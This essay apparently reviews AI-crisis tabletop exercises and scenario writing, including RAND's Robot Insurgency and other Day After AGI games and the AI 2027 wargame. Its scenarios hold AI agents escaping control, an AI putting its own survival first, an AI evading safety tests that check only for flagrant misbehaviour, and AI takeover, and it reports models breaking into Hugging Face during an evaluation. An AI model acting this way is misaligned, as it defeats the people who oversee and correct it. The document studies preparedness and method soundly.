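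These options don't depend on the attacker's identity, but the government could still regret some of them. Drawing up a plan risks little. Cutting off a data centre might also cut off a hospital or a bank, and if the centre turned out to be clean, the government would have done that damage for nothing. Strengthening defences is worthwhile under every explanation, but much of it takes longer than the week between the two turns, so it belongs more in preparation for a crisis than in the response to one.

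The participants saw part of this problem. In all four runs, they doubted that the United States could shut down cyber-physical systems on a wide scale. They asked which systems were most at risk, which could be switched off separately, and how emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Private companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and many of the machines may come from abroad, so any shutdown would need the manufacturers' help. In two runs, participants also raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into their products.

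#### What the committee wanted after the second turn

Once they knew AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. All four also wanted backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care, and a pre-arranged private channel for discussing a rogue AI with China.

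Some useful points came up in only one or two runs. Participants in one run noticed that agents like those in the script would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The committee's plans all relied on talking to companies and allies, so it would need secure communications that didn't depend on ordinary networks. In two runs, participants disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, but others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

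Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that participants thought the government should have. These would cover messages to the public, rapid international cooperation, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing AI research during a cyberattack so that developers could build AI-enabled defences, and rules of engagement against a new kind of opponent. The exercises produced only the titles, so the playbooks still have to be written. The third and fourth could conflict, because developers of defensive AI need large data centres, which are among the things the committee would want to isolate. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which data centres stay on, who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence.

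### Other crises, same format

RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times. Participants disagreed about something harder to settle than the question facing the Robot Insurgency committee, which lacked a fact that investigators might eventually find. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a first turn in which American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

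Participants disagreed most over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured aggressive measures to speed up American development or slow China's, including some that could make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants also differed on how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently. No investigator could resolve these disagreements within a week, but participants wanted the government to be able to check the technical claims of both the company and the Chinese programme.

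Cyber Surprise combines a race with an attack of unknown origin. A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes the six runs RAND held in 2025. In the scenario, China has a new AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and the United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive.

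Many participants still wanted to escalate, by sabotaging the Chinese system or by using their remaining access before it disappeared. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". The committees in Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency were both unsure who had attacked them. The Cyber Surprise committee also held an asset that was losing value by the day, which gave it a reason to act before it knew. This may help explain the escalation, but the groups and scripts also differed, so the comparison can't show that the loss of access caused it.

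In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus created with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which is a good candidate for a no-regret option because it would also help against a natural pandemic. They disagreed about more specific measures, such as whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, partly because they differed on whether AI merely added to existing biological threats or changed their nature.

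RAND also used the format for topics other than national security. Its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 runs of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Participants came from government, companies, civil society and think tanks in the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every run, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond. They also worried that income tax revenue would fall just when demand for public spending rose, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight.

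RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* draws on five tabletop exercises, interviews and a literature review. It identifies three ways companies and civil society could help if governments fell short: managing technical risks, using market pressure to reward safety, and supporting public trust and social stability. These proposals are sensible, but it is hard to tell how much the exercises contributed to them compared with the interviews and the literature.

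The exercises with the most consistently senior participants took place in Europe. RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to hold one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at each. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how the officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks.

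The ministers' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. They still had some influence over the company, but the second turn removed that influence by introducing an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run.

In all three sessions, participants lost time over whether they faced a national crisis, a question that the American scripts mostly settle in advance. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear thresholds, participants debated this instead of responding. This is better evidence than most of what the exercises produce, because observers watched senior officials fail to agree on whether to treat something as a crisis, rather than just hearing a participant's opinion that the government needs a threshold.

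In several of these scenarios, participants on both sides of the Atlantic wanted governments to be able to assess advanced AI themselves, without having to rely on what the developers told them.

### What repeating a scenario can show

RAND kept the exercises short and required no preparation so it could repeat them with varied groups. From a single run, it couldn't tell whether the situation or the participants had shaped the discussion. A former diplomat may steer the discussion to alliances, and a cyber specialist may spend an hour on network security. If every group arrives at the same question, the result is less likely to be due to who took part.

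Both the all-official group in the fourth run of Robot Insurgency and the mostly junior analysts in the third got stuck on attribution, so the problem isn't limited to people with government careers. The points that came up in only two runs are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues don't say which two groups discussed the public's reaction, so we can't tell whether officials or analysts were more likely to think of it.

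Four runs is also a small sample. If only half of all similar groups would raise an issue, it would still come up in all four runs 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With ten runs, as in Viral Uplift, that falls to 0.1%. An issue that comes up in all four runs is probably common, but the share of similar groups that would raise it could be anywhere from about half to all.

Repeating an exercise also helps to find gaps in plans that a single group might miss. If one group in four would notice a particular gap, there is a 32% chance that it would go unnoticed in all of four runs (0.75⁴), but only a 6% chance in all of ten. One mention is enough to identify a gap. The point about compromised telecommunications came up in only one run of Robot Insurgency. It is still sound, but a planner who ranked issues by how often they came up would put it near the bottom.

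These calculations treat the groups as independent samples, which they are not. RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then officials from agencies whose work AGI might affect, and then people recommended by earlier invitees or its own experts, along with policymakers who had shown an interest. People recruited this way may share assumptions that more runs would not reveal, partly because those who think AGI is a distraction are less likely to spend two hours preparing for it.

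RAND has since also combined results from different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 runs, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17. The collection on loss of control and the one on economic effects both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so adding up the totals could count some runs twice.

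### How much the script decides

Participants' choices in Robot Insurgency have no effect on the story. In the first turn, one group might isolate its data centres and telephone Beijing, while another might send ships to the Taiwan Strait. Both get the same second turn, in which the agents have spread around the world and begun to seize factories.

The exercise can show what a group would try and why, but not whether it would work, because the script doesn't change in response. No one plays China either, so participants who propose a joint lockdown of networks never hear a Chinese answer. In the terms Parson collected, the exercise lacks much of what makes something a game, since outcomes don't follow from the separate decisions of several parties. It is closer to a structured discussion among people with assigned points of view.

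Because the story doesn't branch, RAND can compare how the groups respond to nearly the same events, and the facilitator doesn't have to adjudicate moves in a hurry. A branching story would be more realistic, but the four groups might face different crises by the second turn.

The fixed ending also affects what participants take away from the look back. A group that blamed China in the first turn learns that it was wrong and may conclude that governments should be slower to blame China. But its judgement could have been reasonable on the evidence it had, and it would have drawn the opposite lesson if the script had made China guilty. RAND could test for this effect by giving half the groups that other ending.

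The script also supplies the premise that AI agents have escaped human control and spread worldwide. Participants learn this in the second turn as a confirmed fact, so their alarm is not evidence that it could happen. Smith and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control might come about. They say they chose the subject because people often describe the potential harm as very large. Girven likewise says the aim of the exercises is preparedness rather than prediction.

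The script also influenced some of the findings, though less obviously. In RAND's summary of the first turn, the fictional government is struggling to identify the attacker, considering military options against suspected states, and thinking about shutting down digital systems. Participants then asked for faster attribution, ways to deter hostile states, and a capability for targeted shutdowns. They may well have been right, but RAND had already raised these subjects. The demand for communications that don't depend on ordinary networks and the quarrel over armed or hammer-wielding civilians owe less to the script, so they are better evidence of the participants' own thinking.

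An exercise's premise can easily turn into one of its results, as happened in another scenario, Societal Warfare. In this scenario, which RAND ran seven times, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that hostile narratives succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the narratives are convincing. That may be true, but thirteen or so people in a meeting can't establish it. They never tested a narrative on anybody, and the script had already made the campaign work. The exercise shows that participants believed this explanation.

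Changes between runs also make the groups harder to compare. In a footnote, Smith and colleagues mention making small changes to the scenario and the courses of action, based on earlier runs, to sharpen the discussion, but they don't describe the changes. If a later group spent more time on an issue, the reason could be the participants or the revised script.

Revising the exercise between runs has long been part of the method, however. RAND used the Day After format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the researchers ran evolving versions of an exercise about a conflict with Iran six times in five months, using each one to refine their basic concepts. This is a sensible way to develop ideas but a poor way to measure how often people reach a conclusion, because measurement requires the script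 to stay the same.

Analysts then turn hours of talk into a short list, and they have a lot of freedom in how they do it. They decide which judgements were critical, and because the notes include needs that participants only implied, an item can become a finding even if nobody asked for it. Notes organised around missing capabilities and playbooks will also always yield a list of things the government lacks. Participants ask for these things without a budget, so the list can't show what they would give up to get them. By contrast, Intelligence Rising limits players to two actions per turn, which is crude but forces them to choose.

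RAND has made some of this more systematic. Notetakers filled in a standard template for the Societal Warfare runs and the runs on economic effects. In the economic study, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, and people then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. Neither step removes the problem of selection. It would be more convincing if two analysts who hadn't attended the exercises coded the same notes separately and published how often they agreed.

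Smith and colleagues call their report "an initial view", say that the list of capabilities isn't exhaustive, and put off judging which policies are best until there are enough runs to show trends. If the results are treated as preliminary, these weaknesses matter little, and the exercises are an inexpensive way to collect questions that a government should be able to answer before a crisis. The weaknesses become a problem when somebody quotes "participants found" as though it were evidence about AI, China or the public.

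### From an exercise to a real plan

In 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre told the US Senate, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that the government should have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control over AI. The exercises produced much the same advice. It is harder to find a case in which an AI exercise demonstrably changed a plan that officials would use.

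The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 and published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The exercises plausibly influenced the playbook, since they came first, but CISA might have written most of it without them. To identify what the exercises changed, one would need a draft from before they took place, a record of what went wrong in them, and a final version with the corrections.

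Exercises in ordinary cybersecurity have a clearer procedure and purpose. *From Exercises to Real World Readiness Enhancing Cyber Response* (2025) describes how CNA, an American research organisation, helps public authorities prepare for incidents such as ransomware, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. CNA typically holds workshops to develop a response plan, then runs a tabletop exercise to test the draft by having people try to use it. For one large US city, it followed the exercise with an after-action report and an improvement plan. The paper is a contractor's description of its own services, and it isn't about AI.

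The Day After AGI exercises have mostly worked at an earlier stage, where participants say which plans are missing. They may not be able to do more when no draft plan exists. Smith and colleagues propose giving participants in future runs ready-made playbooks to criticise. They also want to give some groups the ability to trace the attack quickly, to see whether it helps.

But the second turn is the same whatever the committee decides, so "helps" could only mean that the committee reaches a decision faster or with less disagreement. To learn whether the decision was good, RAND would need a second turn that depended on it, or someone playing China who could refuse to cooperate.

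Demand for such exercises has spread from the executive branch to Congress. On 21 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, led a tabletop exercise with members of two House committees (described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*). Legislators can use what they learn differently from a Principals Committee. They can't order a data centre to shut down, but they can pass a law specifying who has that authority and fund backup systems in advance.

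## How game play is used to write and correct scenarios

RAND gives every group the same second turn so that it can compare the groups. An author who uses a game to write a scenario, by contrast, wants players to change the story, because each change may reveal a mistake in the draft.

The author starts with a draft scenario that gives dates and a reason for each important decision. Players then take the roles of the main actors. They learn the situation and their character's goals, but they don't have to make the moves in the draft. Someone records each point where a player refuses a scripted move or finds a better one. The author uses these notes to revise the draft and, if there is time, runs the game again.

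The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a long scenario published in April 2025, contains many decisions that a game could test in this way. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and uses its own AI models to speed up its research. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company.

In the darker of the two endings, China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and the American President refuses because the United States is winning. If most people who played the President accepted the offer, the author would have to give the character a stronger motive for refusing or let the treaty happen.

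The scenario's timing could also be wrong. In August 2027, American officials draw up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's domestic competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, but they hold the plan in reserve. If players carried it out in the first half hour of a game, the author would need to explain why the officials wait or have them act sooner.

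The story branches in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it can't be trusted. In the darker ending, the vote is 6–4 in favour. Suppose each of the ten members independently had a 60% chance of voting that way. At least six would do so 63% of the time, the vote would be tied 20% of the time, and a majority would vote to stop 17% of the time. If games produced such varied results, an author would have good reason to write more than one ending, as the project did.

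A refusal doesn't always mean the draft is wrong, since the player may have misunderstood the role or may be trying to win. The author can ask about this in the debrief, and should take a refusal more seriously when several players give the same reason. Agreement can also mislead, because the scenario is now public and many players will have read it. A player who makes the scripted move may simply remember it.

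### How the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. He and his co-authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the whole draft and repeated the process.

An author who writes a scenario in chronological order has to ask what each actor would do next without knowing how the story ends. In the second draft, the author knows which later events need a cause and can add one earlier.

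The authors say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. They finished the darker ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from the same branching point, which took several attempts.

The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. At 8 to 14 players each, the exercises would have filled about 200 to 350 seats, so play was a large part of the effort.

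It is much harder to find out how the exercises changed the scenario. The authors write that their research and the exercises forced them to be more concrete than people usually are in such discussions, and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. But the scenario's main text and the authors' page about the project don't identify any passage they rewrote because of something a player did. The exercises may have changed a great deal, but readers can't tell which events still happened when players tried to avoid them and which ones nobody ever tried to avoid.

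The different kinds of feedback also overlapped. One commentator, in a post also called *AI 2027*, mentions playing the wargame version and sending the authors minor notes on the website before publication. If that person changed the authors' minds about something, it may have been because of the game, the reading or both.

Before the scenario was published, Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but he no longer thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. The team considered setting the story about a year later, but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and wouldn't have changed the story's main implications. That choice is defensible, but it means that an author can learn something from a model or a game and still publish the old date.

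The project set up a clearer system for corrections from readers. It offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A payment leaves a record of who objected and to what. A similar record from the exercises would let readers answer most of the questions about what play contributed.

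### What happens in the project's exercise

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The project has run it more than 30 times. Participants have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Play begins in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the system and is running its own copy. The designers start here because they regard April 2027 as the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. For the story up to the end of 2026, they relied heavily on extending trends in computing power and test results. After April 2027 they expect governments to consider extreme moves, which are hard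 to predict from trends.

This is a sensible place to use a game, but it limits what the game can correct. Players who start in April 2027 can't decide to protect the company's models before the theft. They also can't explore whether China would have acted earlier, although the scenario's Chinese leaders worry about that timing in 2026, when they believe they may have only one chance.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one session and wrote about it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included the President and the President's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the project guided the session. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable, including at training more powerful successors.

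If the introduction and debrief take an hour, the session has time for six rounds, which would cover a year and a half at three months per round. Six turns of Intelligence Rising cover twelve years, which suits questions about whole economies and political systems. Three-month rounds are better for testing a written story, because the author needs to know what the President does between one month's crisis and the next.

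Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human values, or a mixture. The written scenario has no such uncertainty because it specifies that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

The dice let players test the same decisions against different kinds of AI, which a single written story can't do. But the organisers choose the odds, which affect how often people lose control. Suppose people lose control in 80% of games with a misaligned AI and 10% of games with an aligned one. If the dice produce a misaligned AI two-thirds of the time, people lose control in 57% of all games. If they produce one a third of the time, the figure is 33%, even though the players' decisions are no better.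 A tally of endings would therefore partly reflect the organisers' opinion about how hard it is to control AI.

The pace of AI progress is also an input to the game. In Adler's session, AI abilities advanced at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, so neither that session nor 30 more like it could provide evidence about whether that speed is right. The forecast speed is the claim sceptical readers are most likely to dispute.

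Adler pointed out another difficulty, which is that he isn't a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at every intellectual task). No rule can fix this. His plans were probably worse than those a superintelligence would make, so a failed takeover in the game is weak evidence that a real one would fail. If a human player succeeds with an ordinary plan, that may be better evidence that a real takeover could succeed, but only if the other players defended themselves as real governments and companies would.

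The endings vary a good deal, though most runs finish with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments react too slowly and give up power to the leading company, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and in a few runs the crisis grows into a third world war. Every run includes cyberattacks, as expected in a game that opens just after one. The darker published ending includes neither an invasion of Taiwan nor a world war between people. That ending had to follow one path, and players quite often take others.

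### Changing one starting condition

An organiser can also use the game to test a plan by changing one starting condition and keeping the rest the same. One player took part in two of the project's sessions that came close to this. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

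In the other session, China was the cautious and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as the designers expect them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player attributed this to China having much less bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, China must choose between a deal and a race it will probably lose, so it accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the first session, China made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, the United States can refuse and expect to win the race, at some risk of losing control of the AI. In the second session, China had nothing to offer that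 would persuade an American government that didn't care about the risk.

If this explanation is right, a plan such as "the great powers should agree to pause" is missing an important detail, namely who proposes the pause. The plan would also need a separate version for scenarios in which Washington isn't interested.

But two games are too few to show whether the leading country made the difference. If it made none, and humans won half of all games, a human victory followed by an AI victory would still happen 25% of the time. If humans instead won 80% of games led by a cautious United States and 20% of games led by a cautious China, the same results would happen 64% of the time. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the leading country matters at about 72% (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.25)). That is a modest change, much smaller than the word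 "easily" suggests.

The sessions also differed in other ways. The AI player draws new goals each time, and in the game led by China the AI sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. A different draw might have saved the humans. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so a bolder player might also have done better. Because play began about nine months before superintelligence, China had little time to build bargaining power.

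Ten runs, five with each starting condition, would be more informative but still not conclusive. Suppose humans won four of the five games led by the United States and one of the five led by China. If the starting condition had no effect, at least four of the five human victories would fall in the American-led games by chance about 10% of the time. The ten runs would take 40 hours and fill 80 to 140 seats.

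The player's explanation is more useful than the score because people can examine it without another game. The explanation depends mainly on America's lead in computing power. In *AI 2027*, China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and American companies together have 70%. An organiser could give China 30% and see whether its offers were still worthless. If they were, the explanation would be incomplete.

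### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo, turns the habit of asking what each actor would do next into a test for policy proposals. A policy's advocate tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If the story keeps running into difficulties, the policy is probably the cause.

Some proposals fail because they are too vague to turn into a story. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI, for example, leaves open who builds the system, where, and who can order them to stop, and a scenario writer has to fill in those details. A plan to beat China to AGI is more specific, but the story tends to end at the moment of victory. Turner and Kokotajlo borrow a question from the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do during the year before China catches up.

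Other proposals rely on a comparison with the past that fails when the author works out the details. Retraining, for example, has helped workers after earlier waves of automation. In a story about AI that can do all intellectual work, the author has to say which jobs the retrained workers move into, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long before robots can do them too.

A policy can also work well and still miss the main problem. Strict legal liability for AI companies might prevent some careless product releases, but fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 when a Chinese rival is two months behind. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability could still be worthwhile as part of a larger package. They suggest that advocates of such a measure imagine a story in which it does matter, then ask how far that story departs from what they would normally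 expect.

The hardest part of the test is checking for equilibrium, which means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. An author who writes about a treaty may forget that both signatories still have reasons to cheat. Suppose a country gains *g* if it cheats undetected, loses *L* if it gets caught, and faces a probability *d* of detection. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *d*) × *g* is greater than *d* × *L*, which is when *d* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. Governments that believe superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage will see the gain as very large, so a treaty in the story needs inspections that are very likely to detect cheating.

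The project ran into this problem in its own writing. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The authors then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, most of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They say this also changed which policies they consider urgent today.

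The exercises lack this kind of before-and-after record. But the correction came from writing, not play, which suggests that an author can find some of these gaps alone by working through the details. Games should be more useful for finding gaps that the author has no reason to look for. Turner and Kokotajlo say that their exercise produces stories roughly in equilibrium, because each player pursues the goals of one role. Six or ten people looking for ways around a treaty will usually find more than the person who wrote it would.

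Players can also be too reasonable. One reader objected that the equilibrium question makes little sense for leaders who act on ego or impulse, and that a public insult could change American policy even if the country's interests stayed the same. Turner and Kokotajlo allow for actors who make mistakes or fail to coordinate, but want the author to state the reason. A story in which the President rejects a good treaty can pass the test only if it gives a reason, such as wounded pride.

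Passing scrutiny is only a minimum requirement. Turner and Kokotajlo compare it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but which isn't enough to win it. Scrutiny also differs from scenario planning, which *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. Scrutiny shows whether a plan can work in one future that its author has chosen, but a government would also want to know how the plan performs in others.

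### What the project has published since

The AI Futures Project published its new scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It recommends a strategy, called Plan A, rather than predicting what will happen. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Lawfare podcast episode *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* presents the scenario as an example of scenario scrutiny.

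Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains the main rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, but every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart American plans when it has a reason. The authors therefore put much of their effort into showing why China would agree to joint regulation and how each country could detect cheating by the other.

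Their answer assumes that both governments cheat as much as they can. They estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips through customer records and the power demands of large data centres. They calculate that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. The treaty therefore has a time limit, and the plan has to achieve its aims before the hidden chips become dangerous. Scrutiny improved the plan by revealing this limit, which they could easily have missed if they had stopped at the 98.5% estimate.

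The equilibrium question has a large exception for the United States, where the President, Congress and the AI companies don't have to follow their usual incentives. The story can therefore show how Plan A might work once Washington adopted it, but not how Washington would come to adopt it. A reader of the announcement objected that politicians competing over an unpopular technology would have strong motives to take over the AI companies, and that the scenario leaves this possibility out. A game might have raised the issue quickly, since players representing the United States in Intelligence Rising have tried to nationalise Alphabet without a script prompting them. The project did run the session led by a cautious United States on a scenario similar to Plan A, but its announcement doesn't describe what play contributed.

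Readers can also do some of this scrutiny themselves. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that the plan did too little to stop researchers from publishing a much more efficient way to train AI. The reader wanted such research kept from the public, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant asked what would happen after a breakthrough, when both governments would know the method and each could run it in secret on a modest amount of hardware. The first reader replied that this would still be very bad news, and that the restrictions were mainly meant to gain time.

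An objection, a counterproposal and a likely response to it are three moves of a game, and in this case they took only the participants' time. The discussion had no deadline and nobody had to play a part, so participants could choose which questions to answer. One of the scenario's authors also wrote that Plan S, a stricter alternative, might be better than Plan A. A detailed story can therefore pass its authors' test even if they aren't convinced that it describes the best option.

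### Workshops, expert feedback and an existing strategy

Other organisations have involved participants at different stages of the work. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, did so near the beginning. Its report *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants came from government, academia and business and worked partly in breakout groups. CIGI calls the findings preliminary and offers them as a foundation for more detailed scenarios and strategies.

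This early stage doesn't require role-play. A breakout group can list ways AI might threaten national security without anyone speaking for China or a company. Assigned roles become useful later, when a draft contains specific decisions that a player can refuse. In CIGI's case, the presence of the Privy Council Office may matter more than the format, since its staff can take a half-finished idea back into government.

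The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote the five scenarios in *The future of AI* and improved them with structured feedback from experts. They range from a new AI winter, in which progress and investment collapse, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. CFG chose scenarios that were diverse as well as plausible so that policymakers can look for policies that work in all of them. In its review of earlier work, CFG singled out a 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo because it follows one path instead of several.

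Expert feedback and role-play tend to find different mistakes. A chip engineer who reads a draft can point out that a factory would take three years to build, but may not notice that the Chinese government has no reason to wait for it, because a reader judges the moves on the page and doesn't have to look for better ones. Getting feedback on five scenarios also takes much less effort than running a four-hour game for each. If each scenario needed even five games, CFG would have to organise 25, about as many as the AI Futures Project held for *AI 2027*.

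In September 2025, a wargame with 19 leaders of the animal movement started with an existing strategy, which changes what the organiser needs to record. Someone writing a scenario wants to know whether each actor's behaviour makes sense, while someone testing a strategy can accept a rather rough story as long as it tests the strategy's most important assumptions. For example, if a campaign relies on food companies keeping their promises, a player who breaks one for a good commercial reason has exposed a weakness, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

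Leaders of a movement are good participants for a test of this kind because they know its strategy well and can change it afterwards. They are less obviously suited to playing their opponents. If none of the players has worked for a meat company or a technology firm, they may assume these companies have the motives that campaigners attribute to them, which would make the strategy seem stronger or weaker than it is.

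### Whether play makes a story more probable or only more believable

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten important steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. Yet people often find a detailed story easier to believe than a vague one. Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge this in a footnote that mentions the simulation heuristic, a tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine.

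Role-play could make the problem worse. After several runs, the author can supply a motive for every decision and an answer to most objections. Participants remember the events almost as if they had lived through them. Someone who has watched a colleague playing an AI deceive the President can easily picture a real AI doing so, even though the colleague was following a dice roll and a script that made the AI powerful. Parson's warning that people leave these exercises too confident applies to authors as well as players, and the AI Futures Project's staff have sat through the same opening more than 30 times.

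The style of the finished text adds to this effect. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and the authors credit him with the fun parts. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests that readers can take it as either a forecast or speculative fiction meant to persuade. Jasmine Sun, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, likewise described scenario forecasting as a method for both truth-seeking and advocacy. These purposes can conflict, since an advocate has little reason to mention that players often avoided the disaster.

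Play can improve a story's chances, and the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. Suppose that nine of a story's ten steps each have an 80% chance, but the tenth has only a 10% chance because it requires a government to ignore an obvious opportunity. The whole story has a 1.3% chance. If players expose the weak step and the author replaces it with one that has a 60% chance, the story's chance rises to 8%. The revised story is six times as likely but still very unlikely to happen. A reader who moves from doubt to belief because every character now behaves sensibly has changed their mind far more than the correction justifies.

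Game play can only correct mistakes about decisions. Players can show that a President would probably accept a treaty, but not that AI research will speed up fiftyfold by September 2027, as it does in *AI 2027*, because the game takes that progress as given. Realistic behaviour by the characters can still make the technical premises seem more credible. Only a comparison with actual events can show how well the scenario's dated predictions have held up.

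Turner and Kokotajlo recommend outside reviewers, notes that show which parts are uncertain, and several scenarios with different starting conditions. *AI 2027* only partly follows this advice, because its two endings share the same events up to October 2027 and so offer no alternative to a reader who doubts those events. CFG's five scenarios cover a wider range of futures, and including an AI winter among them makes it harder to mistake any one story for the expected future.

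The project could also publish what its players did at the points where the story branches. If the committee had voted on Agent-4 in 20 games and stopped using it in 12, readers would know that the darker ending depended on a choice most groups rejected. The players' backgrounds and the rules would have influenced that figure, but it would still give readers a reason to doubt the story at a specific point, which tends to be hard to notice in a smooth narrative.

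## Language models as players and referees

It would take 80 hours to run the AI Futures Project's exercise 20 times, enough to estimate roughly how often players stop using Agent-4. People's time also limits shorter exercises. RAND held 26 runs of its two economic scenarios between April 2025 and May 2026, or about two a month. Putting more people in each game shifts the burden to the facilitator. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, a game in Berkeley in which about 40 players make deals and a game master has to work out what happens.

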